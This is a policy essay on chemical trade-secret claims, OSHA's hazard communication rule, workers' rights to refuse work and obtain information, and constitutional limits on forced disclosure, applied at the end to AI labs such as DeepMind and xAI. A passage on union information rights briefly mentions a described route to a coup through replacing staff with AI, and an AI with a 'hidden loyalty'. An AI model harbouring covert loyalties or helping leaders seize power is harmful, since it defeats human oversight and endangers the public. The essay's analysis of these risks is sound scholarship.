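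The strongest argument for self-assertion may be security. Every claim sent to a government creates another copy of the secret, which somebody has to protect. EPA expected to spend $36,616 a year storing and guarding claims from the Toxics Release Inventory, partly because of a new requirement for monthly security audits. It expected about eight claims a year, or more than $4,500 per claim.

These are good reasons not to collect and examine every secret, but weaker reasons never to check any. The Canadian claims may have been sound partly because companies knew that a screening officer would read them, and had to pay to file them. Nexreg, a consultancy, lists a fee of C$1,840 for each of a company's first 15 new claims, and half that for small businesses. Companies pay no fee to hide an ingredient under OSHA's rule, but in Canada the fee gives a company that would gain little from secrecy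 a reason to name the ingredient instead.

### How common is overclaiming?

No single rejection rate can be applied to American data sheets. EPA's 1990 pilot tested claims that the law hardly allowed, and the Canadian reviewers saw claims that companies had paid to make. EPA's recent decisions cover many kinds of business information besides chemical names.

The change in EPA's policy after 1982 is more informative, because it affected the same kind of notice under the same law. Companies claimed a new chemical's identity as a trade secret in about 70% of notices when they had to justify the claim, and in 92% eight years after that requirement ended. If the whole increase came from claims that companies would not have bothered to defend, those made up about a quarter of the claims in 1990. This estimate is crude, because other things also changed and some of the original 70% may have been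 unjustified too. It is fairly close to the 28% of cases since 2016 in which EPA denied every claim it reviewed.

Most of the ingredients missing from American data sheets are probably real secrets, but a sizeable minority probably are not. Few of the companies withholding that minority need be lying. When claiming secrecy has no downside and disclosure might help a rival or alarm a customer, a cautious employee will make the claim without thinking much about the legal definition.

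Asking for written reasons appears to discourage some of this, but section 322 shows that people learn little when nobody reads those reasons. Reviewing a random sample would be a sensible compromise. It would cost far less than reviewing every claim, expose fewer secrets to officials, and leave every company with some chance of being checked. OSHA could start without building a register, because manufacturers must already be able to support their claims. It could pick a few hundred data sheets that withhold an ingredient, ask each company for its evidence, and have its own scientists check the hazard information at the same time.

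## Did the right to know make workplaces safer?

The right to know probably made workplaces safer, but nobody has measured by how much. The Hazard Communication Standard can prevent an injury only if a manufacturer writes an accurate data sheet, an employer makes it available, and someone understands it and acts on it. Studies, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s, found frequent failures at every stage. There is much less evidence on whether fewer workers fell ill.

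Workers can find out more about the chemicals they handle than they once could. Carle's *A Hazardous Mix* describes a 1972 federal survey in which 85,000 products, accounting for 70% of workers' exposures, carried only a trade name. Neither employers nor employees knew which chemicals were in 90% of those products. By 2004, when OSHA reviewed the first twenty years of its hazard communication standard in *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace*, a generation of workers had never had a job without access to such information.

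### Which employers complied

In 1990 and 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, sent questionnaires to nearly 2,000 randomly chosen employers in manufacturing, construction and services such as car repair and dry cleaning. After removing businesses that had closed or did not fit, it had 1,120 replies, a response rate of 77%.

GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1991) reports that 52% of the employers who received data sheets failed at least one of three basic duties: keeping the sheets, training staff and labelling containers. The failure rate was 58% among employers with fewer than 20 staff and 20% among those with 500 or more.

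The true rates may have been worse, because employers reported on themselves and GAO did not consider whether they had a written programme. It also left out the half of all employers who said they had never received a data sheet, although many of them reported having chemicals that were probably hazardous.

About 29% of small employers knew little or nothing about the rule, and 39% of the others did not realise that it applied to businesses with ten or fewer workers. OSHA had relied heavily on trade associations to publicise it, but up to 60% of small employers did not belong to one.

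Inspectors recorded fewer failures than the survey did, finding violations at 26% of the worksites they visited in fiscal years 1989 and 1990. They mostly went to places with serious accidents, complaints or dangerous work, where more violations would be expected, but they seldom visited the smallest businesses, where compliance was worst.

Hazard communication is still the second most cited OSHA standard, after fall protection. OSHA issued more than 7,000 citations for it in fiscal 2003, with an average penalty of roughly $190. Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025* gives a final count of 3,010 violations for fiscal 2025, and Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 1,961 for fiscal 2026.

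This does not show a steep improvement, because the 2026 figure covers only October to August and omits state agencies, according to EHS Today's *Top 10 OSHA Violations of 2026* (2026). Citations also fell for all ten of the most cited standards that year, which suggests a change in enforcement as much as a change in how employers handle chemicals. In Minnesota, which runs its own programme, hazard communication and the state's right-to-know rule together drew 475 citations in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as any other standard, according to Minnesota OSHA.

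Small employers still receive the most hazard communication citations, according to *Small employers rack up the most HazCom violations* (2026) by J. J. Keller, a company that sells compliance products. That alone doesn't show that small employers comply less often, because most businesses are small, but it fits what GAO found 35 years ago.

### How accurate the data sheets were

An employer can follow every rule and still hand workers a bad data sheet. In a 1991 study for OSHA, a physician and a toxicologist compared sheets with standard reference works. OSHA puts the sample at 150 sheets, while GAO gives 134. The results were poor:

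| Information on the sheet | Share of sheets that had it right |
|---|---|
| First aid | 76% |
| Protective equipment | 47% |
| Exposure limits | 47% |
| Health effects | 37% |
| All four | 11% |

This was a strict test, since one omission was enough for a sheet to fail. The reviewers classed only 10% of the sheets as inaccurate overall, and the newer sheets seemed better than the older ones.

Safety data sheets were weakest on slow or hidden harm. In one study of 678 sheets for lead and ethylene glycol ethers, which can damage reproduction, 62% did not mention the reproductive system. Another study covered sheets from 30 manufacturers of toluene diisocyanate, a chemical that causes asthma, and only half listed asthma. Some of the others used phrases such as "allergic respiratory sensitization". This wording is correct and OSHA accepts it, but a worker who has started wheezing may not know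 that it means asthma.

First aid advice also had errors. In a 1999 study of 56 sheets, nearly all had at least minor ones, and sheets often suggested making a patient vomit when that could do further damage.

Knowing a chemical's name may not protect a worker if the data sheet recommends the wrong gloves. A university researcher spilled a drop or so of dimethylmercury on a latex glove, the type the data sheet recommended. The researcher knew exactly which chemical it was, but it went through the latex almost instantly, and the researcher died ten months later. A painter who obtains the name of a secret additive could have the same problem, because the standard doesn't require anyone to test whether a chemical penetrates gloves.

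OSHA objected in 2004 that these studies were small and often old, and that nobody had done a comprehensive one. This is a reasonable criticism of each study alone, but Canada's reviewers also found faults in about 95% of the sheets they checked. It seems unlikely that so many separate checks were wrong in the same direction.

The more recent evidence comes mainly from nanomaterials, substances made of extremely small particles. *NanoSafe III* cites work by Eastlake and colleagues, who rated 67 data sheets for commercial nanomaterials after the 2012 revision and judged 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Suppliers often copy the sheet for the ordinary form of a material, even though tiny particles can behave differently. In South Korea, *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* examined 125 sheets from 31 workplaces and found that 15 weren't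 in Korean, although the law requires it. But new materials are harder to document well, and a sheet for an established chemical such as toluene is probably much better.

Some safety data sheets described the product correctly but left out hazards that arose when workers used it. During the rulemaking for the 2024 revision, California's safety agency told OSHA about a hair-smoothing product that gave off formaldehyde when salon staff used it. Neither the label nor the sheet mentioned this, according to OSHA's *Hazard Communication Collection of Information Related Comments*. Chemical companies argued that they had never had to classify hazards that arise in a customer's workplace. OSHA disagreed and made the duty explicit in the 2024 text.

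Before that, OSHA had done little to find out which manufacturers wrote bad sheets. When inspectors noticed an error, they usually wrote to the manufacturer to ask for a correction. This often worked, but in 1991 GAO found that OSHA kept no central file of the letters, so it couldn't tell which companies repeatedly made mistakes.

### How much workers understood

In another 1991 study for OSHA, 91 workers each read four data sheets and answered questions about them. On average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with plain instructions, such as how to put out a fire or which equipment to wear. They had more trouble working out which organs a chemical could damage, and whether the harm would come at once or after years of exposure.

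Educated workers also had trouble understanding safety data sheets. In a separate test, 75 printing workers with an average of 15 years of schooling scored 66%. At a large research laboratory where the workers were trained and spoke English as their first language, 39% called the sheets difficult to understand.

Clearer writing might help. Eighteen of the 91 workers also read an International Chemical Safety Card, a shorter summary built from standard phrases, and scored between 6% and 23% higher than they had on the data sheets. The group was very small, but the result supports OSHA's 2012 move to standardized wording.

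These tests measured what people understood with the sheet in front of them, but a painter on a scaffold has to work from memory. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* found fewer than ten studies that looked specifically at recall, so very little is known about how much of a sheet or label workers remember.

In GAO's survey, 55% of employers who received data sheets said that most were too technical for their employees, and 32% said that most were too technical for managers. OSHA replied to such criticism by saying that much of a data sheet is meant for doctors, hygienists and safety engineers, while workers mainly rely on labels and training. This division is sensible, but it depends on training, which small employers found the hardest part of complying. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1992), a second report on the same survey, found that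 almost 80% of the small employers who seemed to be complying had some difficulty with training. Their main complaints were that they lacked the expertise and that the data sheets were too complex to teach from.

### Predicted and measured effects on health

OSHA wrote in 1983 that the standard "will reduce the incidence of chemically-related occupational illnesses and injuries" in manufacturing. In 2012 it forecast that the new labels and data sheets would prevent 43 deaths and more than 500 injuries and illnesses a year. In 2024 it was more cautious. It expected "modest improvements in worker health and safety" from the latest revision and said it could not quantify them, but it estimated that the changes would save $29.8 million a year.

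Nobody appears to have checked the earlier forecasts against what happened. The closest thing to a measurement is GAO's survey of employers. About 17% believed the standard had reduced injuries, and 16% believed it had reduced illnesses. Most saw no effect, and only about 1% thought injuries had increased.

This is weak evidence either way. Employers gave opinions, not injury records, and those who had paid for a programme might have wanted to believe it worked. But a business with five employees may go years without a chemical injury, so its owner could easily see no change even if the risk had halved.

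A better study would be difficult, partly because many diseases take so long to appear. *Improving Workplace Hazard Communication* (Fagotto and Fung, 2002) gives the example of asbestos, which scars the lungs and causes cancer without early signs that a worker would notice. If a contractor switched to a safer thinner in 1988, the benefit might be a cancer that one of the painters did not get in 2015, which no injury log would show.

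The logs are incomplete. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general was still criticising gaps in the injury data that employers send to OSHA, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). The right to know may also increase reported illness even if actual illness falls, because a painter who learns from a data sheet that solvents cause dizziness is more likely to report it.

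During the same period, states had their own right-to-know laws, a 1986 federal law required factories to report toxic releases, and manufacturers faced lawsuits for failing to warn customers. Any of these could have made a company more careful.

The best opportunity to measure the rule's effect was to compare chemical burns in factories, which had to comply from May 1986, with those on building sites, which the rule did not cover until May 1988. But building sites were already getting labelled containers, so the rule was already partly affecting the comparison group. Many employers in both groups were also ignoring the rule. Even a careful study might have found no difference, and two years would have been far too short to detect any effect on cancer.

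### Who acted on the information

The best evidence that the standard changed anything is that almost 30% of employers in GAO's survey said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of something on a data sheet. This matters more than their opinions about injuries because it is a specific action that ends workers' exposure to the original chemical.

The result is still modest, because GAO concentrated on employers who appeared to comply with the rules. About half of all employers had received no data sheets, and about half of the rest were breaking the rules, so these answers describe about a quarter of employers. If no other employers switched to a safer chemical, only about 7% of all employers did. GAO also relied on the employers' own statements that the replacements were safer.

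Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reached a similar view in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book about laws meant to reduce risks by making organisations publish information. They thought that employers had responded to the standard more than workers had. They argue more generally that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, at the time they make them. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Chemical Hazards to Reduce Workplace Health and Safety Risks*, a later version of their case study, predicted that the 2012 revision would help by making different manufacturers' hazard evaluations consistent.

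The argument fits the paint thinner well. A contractor choosing between two thinners can compare their data sheets as well as their prices. OSHA called this one of the most important uses of the sheets and said that many employers did it routinely. The contractor may also have to pay if a painter falls ill. The painter doesn't choose the thinner, but may wear better gloves or open a door after reading its sheet.

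Large employers seem to have benefited more from the standard than small ones. Among employers that appeared to comply, over 67% of large ones thought it had been good for their workers, compared with about 45% of small ones. Large employers had far more paperwork, but they are also more likely to have someone whose job is to read it. Half of them held at least 250 data sheets, while half of the small employers held eight or fewer.

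Accurate information did not protect workers when nobody acted on it. At a paper mill in Pennington, Alabama, sodium hydrosulfide drained into a sewer, mixed with sulfuric acid and produced hydrogen sulfide gas that killed two contractors. The manufacturer had correctly stated in its data sheet that the chemical gives off this gas on contact with acid, and had advised keeping large spills out of sewers. Federal investigators found that the contractors lacked the training to understand the danger.

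In *Worker “Right to Know” in 30-Year Retrospect* (2007), one of the people who negotiated the original rule called the outcome a "mixture of success, frustration and unmet expectations". That seems about right, but disclosure should also be compared with the alternative of OSHA limiting exposure to each chemical separately. OSHA set such standards for 31 chemicals in its first fifty years, and the two most recent, for silica and beryllium, took 19 years each, according to *U.S. Workers Aren’t Being Warned About Hazardous Chemicals*, a statement by the campaign group BlueGreen Alliance. The Hazard Communication Standard covered about 650,000 products by 2004. For most of them, even a flawed data sheet was probably more than OSHA would have provided otherwise.

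## What can workers do with the information once they have it?

A painter who learns from a data sheet that a thinner is dangerous can complain, ask OSHA to inspect, refuse the work in some circumstances, or take the matter to a union, but cannot order the contractor to buy a different thinner. American law protects all four actions, though some much better than others.

### Refusing dangerous work

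The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not mention a right to refuse dangerous work. In a 1973 regulation, the Labor Department interpreted the Act as including one, and a manufacturer challenged that regulation before the US Supreme Court in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step onto the screen to clear it. Several had fallen partly through, and in June 1974 one fell to the floor and died. Twelve days later, a foreman told two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's own new orders. They had already complained to two managers, and Deemer had contacted OSHA the day before. They refused, and the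 company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The justices unanimously upheld the regulation. Its conditions are strict, and their wording had not changed by January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*. An employee may refuse a task only if:

- the employee refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative;
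- a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury;
- there is too little time to remove the danger through the usual channels, such as an OSHA inspection;
- the employee has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem without success.

Suppose a contractor sends a painter into a closed tank to spray thinner, with no ventilation or respirator. If the contractor ignores a complaint, the painter can probably refuse the work. The painter can learn from the data sheet that the vapour can be deadly in a confined space, and the sheet is also good evidence that a reasonable person would be afraid.

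The painter with the rash is in a weaker position, because a rash is not usually a serious injury and there is time to call OSHA. There is also time to call OSHA about a solvent that may cause cancer after twenty years, even though the disease could kill. The right to refuse is therefore least useful against slow hazards, the ones workers are least likely to notice without a data sheet.

Even when a refusal is justified, the regulation does not require the employer to pay for the work refused, and the justices left open whether Deemer and Cornwell should get their six hours' pay. Employees cannot order the employer to correct the hazard or clear other people from the area. An employer may also discipline or dismiss them if a court later decides that they acted unreasonably.

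### Refusing until the employer answers

Congress considered a right of refusal more closely tied to information while writing the Act in 1970. Under a bill sponsored by Representative Dominick Daniels, workers could have asked the government whether a substance in their workplace was toxic. If it was, the employer would have had 60 days to tell them about the hazards and precautions and provide protective equipment. After that, anyone still exposed to toxic levels without that information and equipment could have stayed away from the danger on full pay. Opponents called this "strike with pay", and Daniels offered to drop the provision before the House chose a rival bill without it.

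New Jersey adopted a similar right in 1983. A worker whose written request for information goes unanswered can refuse work on full pay. Under the text published by the state, the refusal can last until the employer answers, and an employer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of at least $2,500.

New Jersey's right to refuse work better suits someone who lacks information. The federal regulation requires workers to already know enough to show that they are in serious danger, while New Jersey requires them to show only that they asked for information and got no answer. The employer therefore bears the consequences of the delay. But the right probably doesn't defeat a trade secret claim, since an employer can answer with a survey that withholds the chemical's secret name.

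This right, like most of the state's workplace rules, now mainly benefits public employees. The New Jersey Administrative Code gives it to them except in some cases. A state brochure advises workers to call the health department before they refuse work, which is sensible given the possible consequences of a mistake.

Another New Jersey law, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, covers more than the worker's own safety. Montague writes in *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #42* that it covers refusals to take part in acts that an employee reasonably believes are illegal, fraudulent or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety and welfare. Montague read this as a right to refuse polluting work without proving an imminent hazard. An AI engineer who feared harm to strangers would find this law more useful than *Whirlpool*. But it would be difficult to show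 a clear mandate against the customer's use of the AI, especially if the customer were a government acting lawfully.

### Protection from retaliation

Deemer and Cornwell relied on section 11(c) of the federal Act, which forbids anyone to dismiss or discriminate against an employee for complaining about safety, testifying, or exercising "any right afforded by this Act". It also covers employees who ask OSHA for information. Without this protection, few people would risk using their other rights. Whirlpool's safety director told Deemer and Cornwell that they "had better stop and think" when they asked for OSHA's telephone number.

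Section 11(c) has well-known weaknesses. An employee has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, so someone who spends the first month looking for another job or a lawyer may lose the claim. Only the department can take the employer to court, and federal appeals courts have held that employees cannot bring their own suits under the section. If officials decide that a case is too weak or too expensive, the employee has to seek protection under another law.

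It can also be slow. The department sued Whirlpool over two reprimands and six hours' pay about a month after the refusal, but the Supreme Court did not rule until February 1980, more than five years later. OSHA's separate citation over the fatal fall took nearly five years to get through the review commission, which then gave Whirlpool another six months to correct the hazard.

New Jersey's right-to-know law also sets a 30-day deadline, but it can run from when the employee learns of the violation. If there is evidence that the employee had used a right under the law, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had just cause for its action. Anyone can also sue an employer for breaking this law. These provisions help because employers rarely admit to punishing someone for asking questions, and employees seldom have the documents to prove it.

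### What a union can ask for

Workers have stronger rights when they act together. The US Supreme Court noted in *Whirlpool* that the National Labor Relations Act already protected employees who went on strike over safety. The Act also requires employers to bargain in good faith with a recognised union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Courts have long held that this duty includes giving the union the information it needs to bargain or handle members' grievances.

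Unions used this duty to obtain chemical information before OSHA had a general rule. In 1982 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided three cases together: *Minnesota Mining*, *Colgate-Palmolive* and *Borden Chemical*. Unions had asked the companies for the names of the chemicals their members worked with and for other health and safety information. The companies objected that some of it was irrelevant, confidential or a trade secret.

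The Board ruled for the unions on the main point, holding that exposure to chemicals is a condition of employment, so a union may investigate it before anyone falls ill. The companies had to hand over the chemical names that were not trade secrets, and medical data without details that identified individuals.

The Board told each company and union to bargain over the conditions for disclosing trade secrets, such as who could see a formula and what those people could do with it. If the two sides could not agree, they could return to the Board, which would weigh the union's need against the company's interest in secrecy. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld this approach in 1983.

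A union could therefore seek the name of a secret additive even when, outside emergencies, OSHA's original rule gave such names only to health professionals. The union also did not have to cite one of the seven health reasons that OSHA lists. But bargaining over how to disclose a name gives a reluctant company another chance to delay, and the painter without a union cannot use this route. A union that instead acts as a designated representative under OSHA's rule follows a fixed procedure, with a deadline for the manufacturer's reply.

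The Board chose bargaining partly because the Supreme Court had recently overruled it for giving a secret too little protection. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), a power company had rejected employees for a job because of their scores on aptitude tests. Their union wanted the questions, the answer sheets and the scores with employees' names to prepare a grievance. The company offered to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union, and to release the scores of employees who consented. The Board ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, with restrictions on copying and use.

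The Court held that a union's need for information did not entitle it to receive that information in whatever form it liked. It found that the Board had gone too far, because a leak could ruin the tests and the restrictions might not prevent one. It also accepted the company's demand for consent.

This is somewhat in tension with *Auchter*, in which the Third Circuit refused six years later to make workers go through health professionals to get chemical names. The facts explain much of the difference, because requiring an expert intermediary is much more reasonable when workers have access to one. Detroit Edison had offered to let the union choose a psychologist, while many workers in *Auchter* could not find a health professional to help them.

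### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If they succeed, they would have the first union at a leading AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

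The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favour, but only its members at DeepMind had taken part. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of what the other staff want. The proposed bargaining unit had around 1,000 people.

The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries using its AI, and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* lists stronger whistleblower protection as another demand. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to bring major improvements to products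 such as Gemini.

Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026) reported that the workers wanted greater transparency about how Google deploys its AI, but their main published demands do not include a specific right to be told. This seems like an omission, since the right of refusal they asked for depends on knowing how their work is used. One employee told Computer Weekly that the leadership had repeatedly described the Israeli military's use of their work as administrative. The employee objected even to administrative uses, but colleagues who would accept them need some way to check whether the description is true.

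Google declined voluntary recognition on 19 May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson describing the unions' request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Google offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period, which the two sides could extend. Reuters reported that if the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

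The staff have not yet voted. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that about 1,200 London employees would vote soon and that the union would win if more voted yes than no. Organisers hope more than half will vote. They think the researchers have more bargaining power than most employees because Google would struggle to replace them. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that another union, Prospect, has gained permission to recruit at Google's UK offices under a new law on workplace access.

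DeepMind's researchers have also had contracts that bar them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Sofia Liguori published the clause after resigning, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now plans to amend it. Such a clause would make information much less useful, because an employee who learned of a troubling contract might be afraid to criticise it publicly, even after leaving.

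### Would a union be entitled to know how models are used?

No court seems to have decided whether an AI lab must tell a union what its models are used for. A union would probably struggle to win such a case under American law, because the 1982 rulings rested on the danger to the workers themselves. An engineer's health, pay and hours do not normally change when a government starts using a model for surveillance.

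Courts are also reluctant to make companies bargain over which business to take on or give up. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, but not over its decision to end the contract. Since the cleaners could not insist on bargaining over a decision that eliminated their jobs, AI lab engineers will have trouble insisting on bargaining over a new customer when their jobs are not at stake.

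A union would have a better case if it linked its request for information to discipline, because whether an employer can dismiss someone for refusing a task is plainly a condition of employment. The union could argue that, to negotiate a right of moral refusal, it needs to know what kinds of military or surveillance work its members may have to do. That argument might get it a general description of the projects, but probably not the contracts or the model instructions.

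Internal deployment is more promising. If a lab uses AI to monitor its engineers, assess their work or replace them, it is changing their conditions of employment. A union could reasonably ask which jobs the system will take over and what records it keeps on staff. The answers would include part of what Davidson and colleagues want employees to know about AI projects, since one route to a coup they describe begins with leaders replacing staff with AI. But information about job losses may not show whether the AI has a hidden loyalty.

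British law covers DeepMind's London staff and gives recognised unions a right to information. An employer must disclose information if the union would be seriously hampered in bargaining without it and good industrial relations practice would call for disclosure. But the duty covers only the subjects on which the employer recognises the union. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, those subjects are normally pay, hours and holidays.

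This is why the wording of Google's reply in May matters. According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that they can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. If that view prevails, winning the ballot would give the union little legal right to learn how the models are used. The right to information also has exceptions for national security, for information the employer received in confidence, and for disclosures that would seriously damage the business. Google could probably invoke at least one of these for much of its Pentagon work.

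The two sides can still agree to bargain over more than the law requires, and staff could ask for disclosure as part of the agreement. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews could restore some of the leverage employees have lost. A union representative in those reviews would learn about proposed uses early enough to object, although the company would no doubt want a promise of confidentiality first.

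A right of moral refusal would also help some staff more than others. An engineer assigned to a drone project could ask what the project is for and decline it, but one who improves Gemini's reasoning has no separate military task to refuse, and may have to choose between accepting every use of the model and leaving the job.

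## Can the law make a company reveal trade secrets to its employees?

A union can ask an AI lab how its models are used, but only a law could make every lab answer. A lab challenging such a federal or state law would probably make two constitutional arguments. The first is that a trade secret is property, which the government may not take for public use without paying. The second is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Makers of pesticides, chemicals and cigarettes have tried the property argument, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now using both against California.

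### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it with the EPA and submit test data on its safety. In 1978 Congress let the EPA publish much of this data and use one company's data to judge a rival's application. Monsanto, which could spend 14 to 22 years developing a new active ingredient, sued, arguing that the government was taking its trade secrets.

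In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. But a company can lose a secret through regulation without the government having "taken" it. That depends on the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it upsets expectations on which the company reasonably relied when it invested. The last factor decided the case, and the result varied with the date on which Monsanto had submitted its data:

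- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not mention secrecy, so Monsanto had no good reason to expect it. Disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred EPA from disclosing them. Breaking that promise would be a taking, and the government would owe compensation.
- From October 1978, companies knew in advance what EPA could do with their data. Disclosure was not a taking.

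Monsanto objected that it had no real choice, since it could not sell a pesticide without handing over the data. The justices replied that the government may regulate pesticides, and that a company acts voluntarily when it knows the conditions and submits its data to gain the advantages of registration. The conditions only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The choice was less free than "voluntarily" suggests, but the principle lets lawmakers set a wide range of conditions if they announce them first.

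Even the 1978 law gave manufacturing processes extra protection. EPA could disclose them only after deciding that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

### How the Third Circuit used the ruling

A year later, in *Auchter*, the Third Circuit suspected that OSHA had protected chemical companies so generously because it feared the Constitution required it to. The judges thought this fear was misplaced. They suggested that OSHA could demand even formulas and manufacturing processes as a condition of sale, based on *Monsanto* and their own 1977 decision that nuclear regulators could make Westinghouse disclose proprietary information as a condition of licensing.

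That suggestion reads *Monsanto* a little too broadly. Monsanto got a registration in exchange for its data, while a company that makes paint thinner gets only OSHA's permission to keep selling it.

The Third Circuit decided an actual takings claim that October, in *Hughey*. Companies objected that New Jersey would not let them keep the names of its 835 special health hazards secret. Judge Gibbons (1985), who had also written *Auchter*, rejected the claim in two sentences, holding that *Monsanto* required it. New Jersey had never promised to keep these names secret. The companies had also described their secrets only in general terms, which made it hard to judge what they would lose.

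*Hughey* is a strong precedent for disclosure, since the public could learn the names without signing anything. But the passage is so short that it gives little idea of how much disclosure the judges would have allowed.

### Cigarette recipes in Massachusetts

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), however, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that a Massachusetts disclosure law was an unconstitutional taking. The law, passed in 1996, required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if they had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publishing it could reduce risks to public health. Philip Morris and other manufacturers argued that the recipes were among their most valuable secrets.

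The judges who struck down the law did not all give the same reasons. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella applied the three factors from *Monsanto* and reached the opposite result. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades with the help of state trade secret law, and publication would have permanently destroyed the recipes' value. Torruella accepted that Massachusetts wanted to protect health, but doubted that publishing whole recipes would do much to protect it. The companies would have received nothing comparable to a pesticide registration, because they were already selling a legal product.

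*Reilly* and *Hughey* are not easy to reconcile, since the laws in both cases could make trade secrets public. The strength of the health justification partly explains the different outcomes. New Jersey denied secrecy only to substances it had listed as especially dangerous, while the Massachusetts law covered every additive, harmless or not. A firefighter can use the name of an explosive chemical, but it is harder to see how it would help a smoker, who already knows that cigarettes kill, to learn that a brand contains cocoa.

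Who receives the secret probably matters more for a law about employees. A manufacturer loses little if a painter learns an additive's name under a confidentiality agreement, but publishing the name gives it to rivals. Federal law already made cigarette companies give the government a list of their additives, but the list did not have to identify brands and officials had to keep it confidential. Massachusetts could have written a law more like that one.

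The Supreme Court has since made it harder to argue that permission to sell a product is a fair exchange for a secret. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that made growers hand over part of their raisin crop. The justices said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of the crop, and they distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. Chemical right-to-know laws fit that description well, but a law about AI fits it only if a court accepts that a language model is hazardous in a similar sense.

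### When the government can make a company speak

Courts apply several tests to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses. Commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a business transaction, normally gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

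A looser test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), covers some factual disclosures. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Appeals courts have since extended the test to disclosures with other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat came from.

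Chemical labels should easily survive a First Amendment challenge, because warnings such as "Danger: flammable liquid" are factual and uncontroversial. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 against notices that California required in pregnancy centres, it said it was not questioning the kind of health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

There is less law on what an employer must tell its own staff about other subjects. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a labour board rule that made employers display a poster about the right to join a union. The court relied on a statute that protects employers' speech, which it interpreted using First Amendment cases. A year later the full court rejected part of this reasoning when it held that the *Zauderer* test is not limited to preventing deception. The government had also written the poster's message. A rule requiring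 a lab to tell its engineers about a contract would be easier to defend because the lab would be reporting its own facts.

### xAI's challenge to California

The main test for AI companies so far is California's Assembly Bill 2013. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics that include who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain personal information. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, and that the law would show competitors what is in them (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

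On 4 March 2026 a federal trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had conceded that AI developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. The New Jersey chemical companies had made a similar mistake forty years earlier, possibly also because it is awkward to describe a secret in a public lawsuit. xAI can still try to fix this with more specific evidence.

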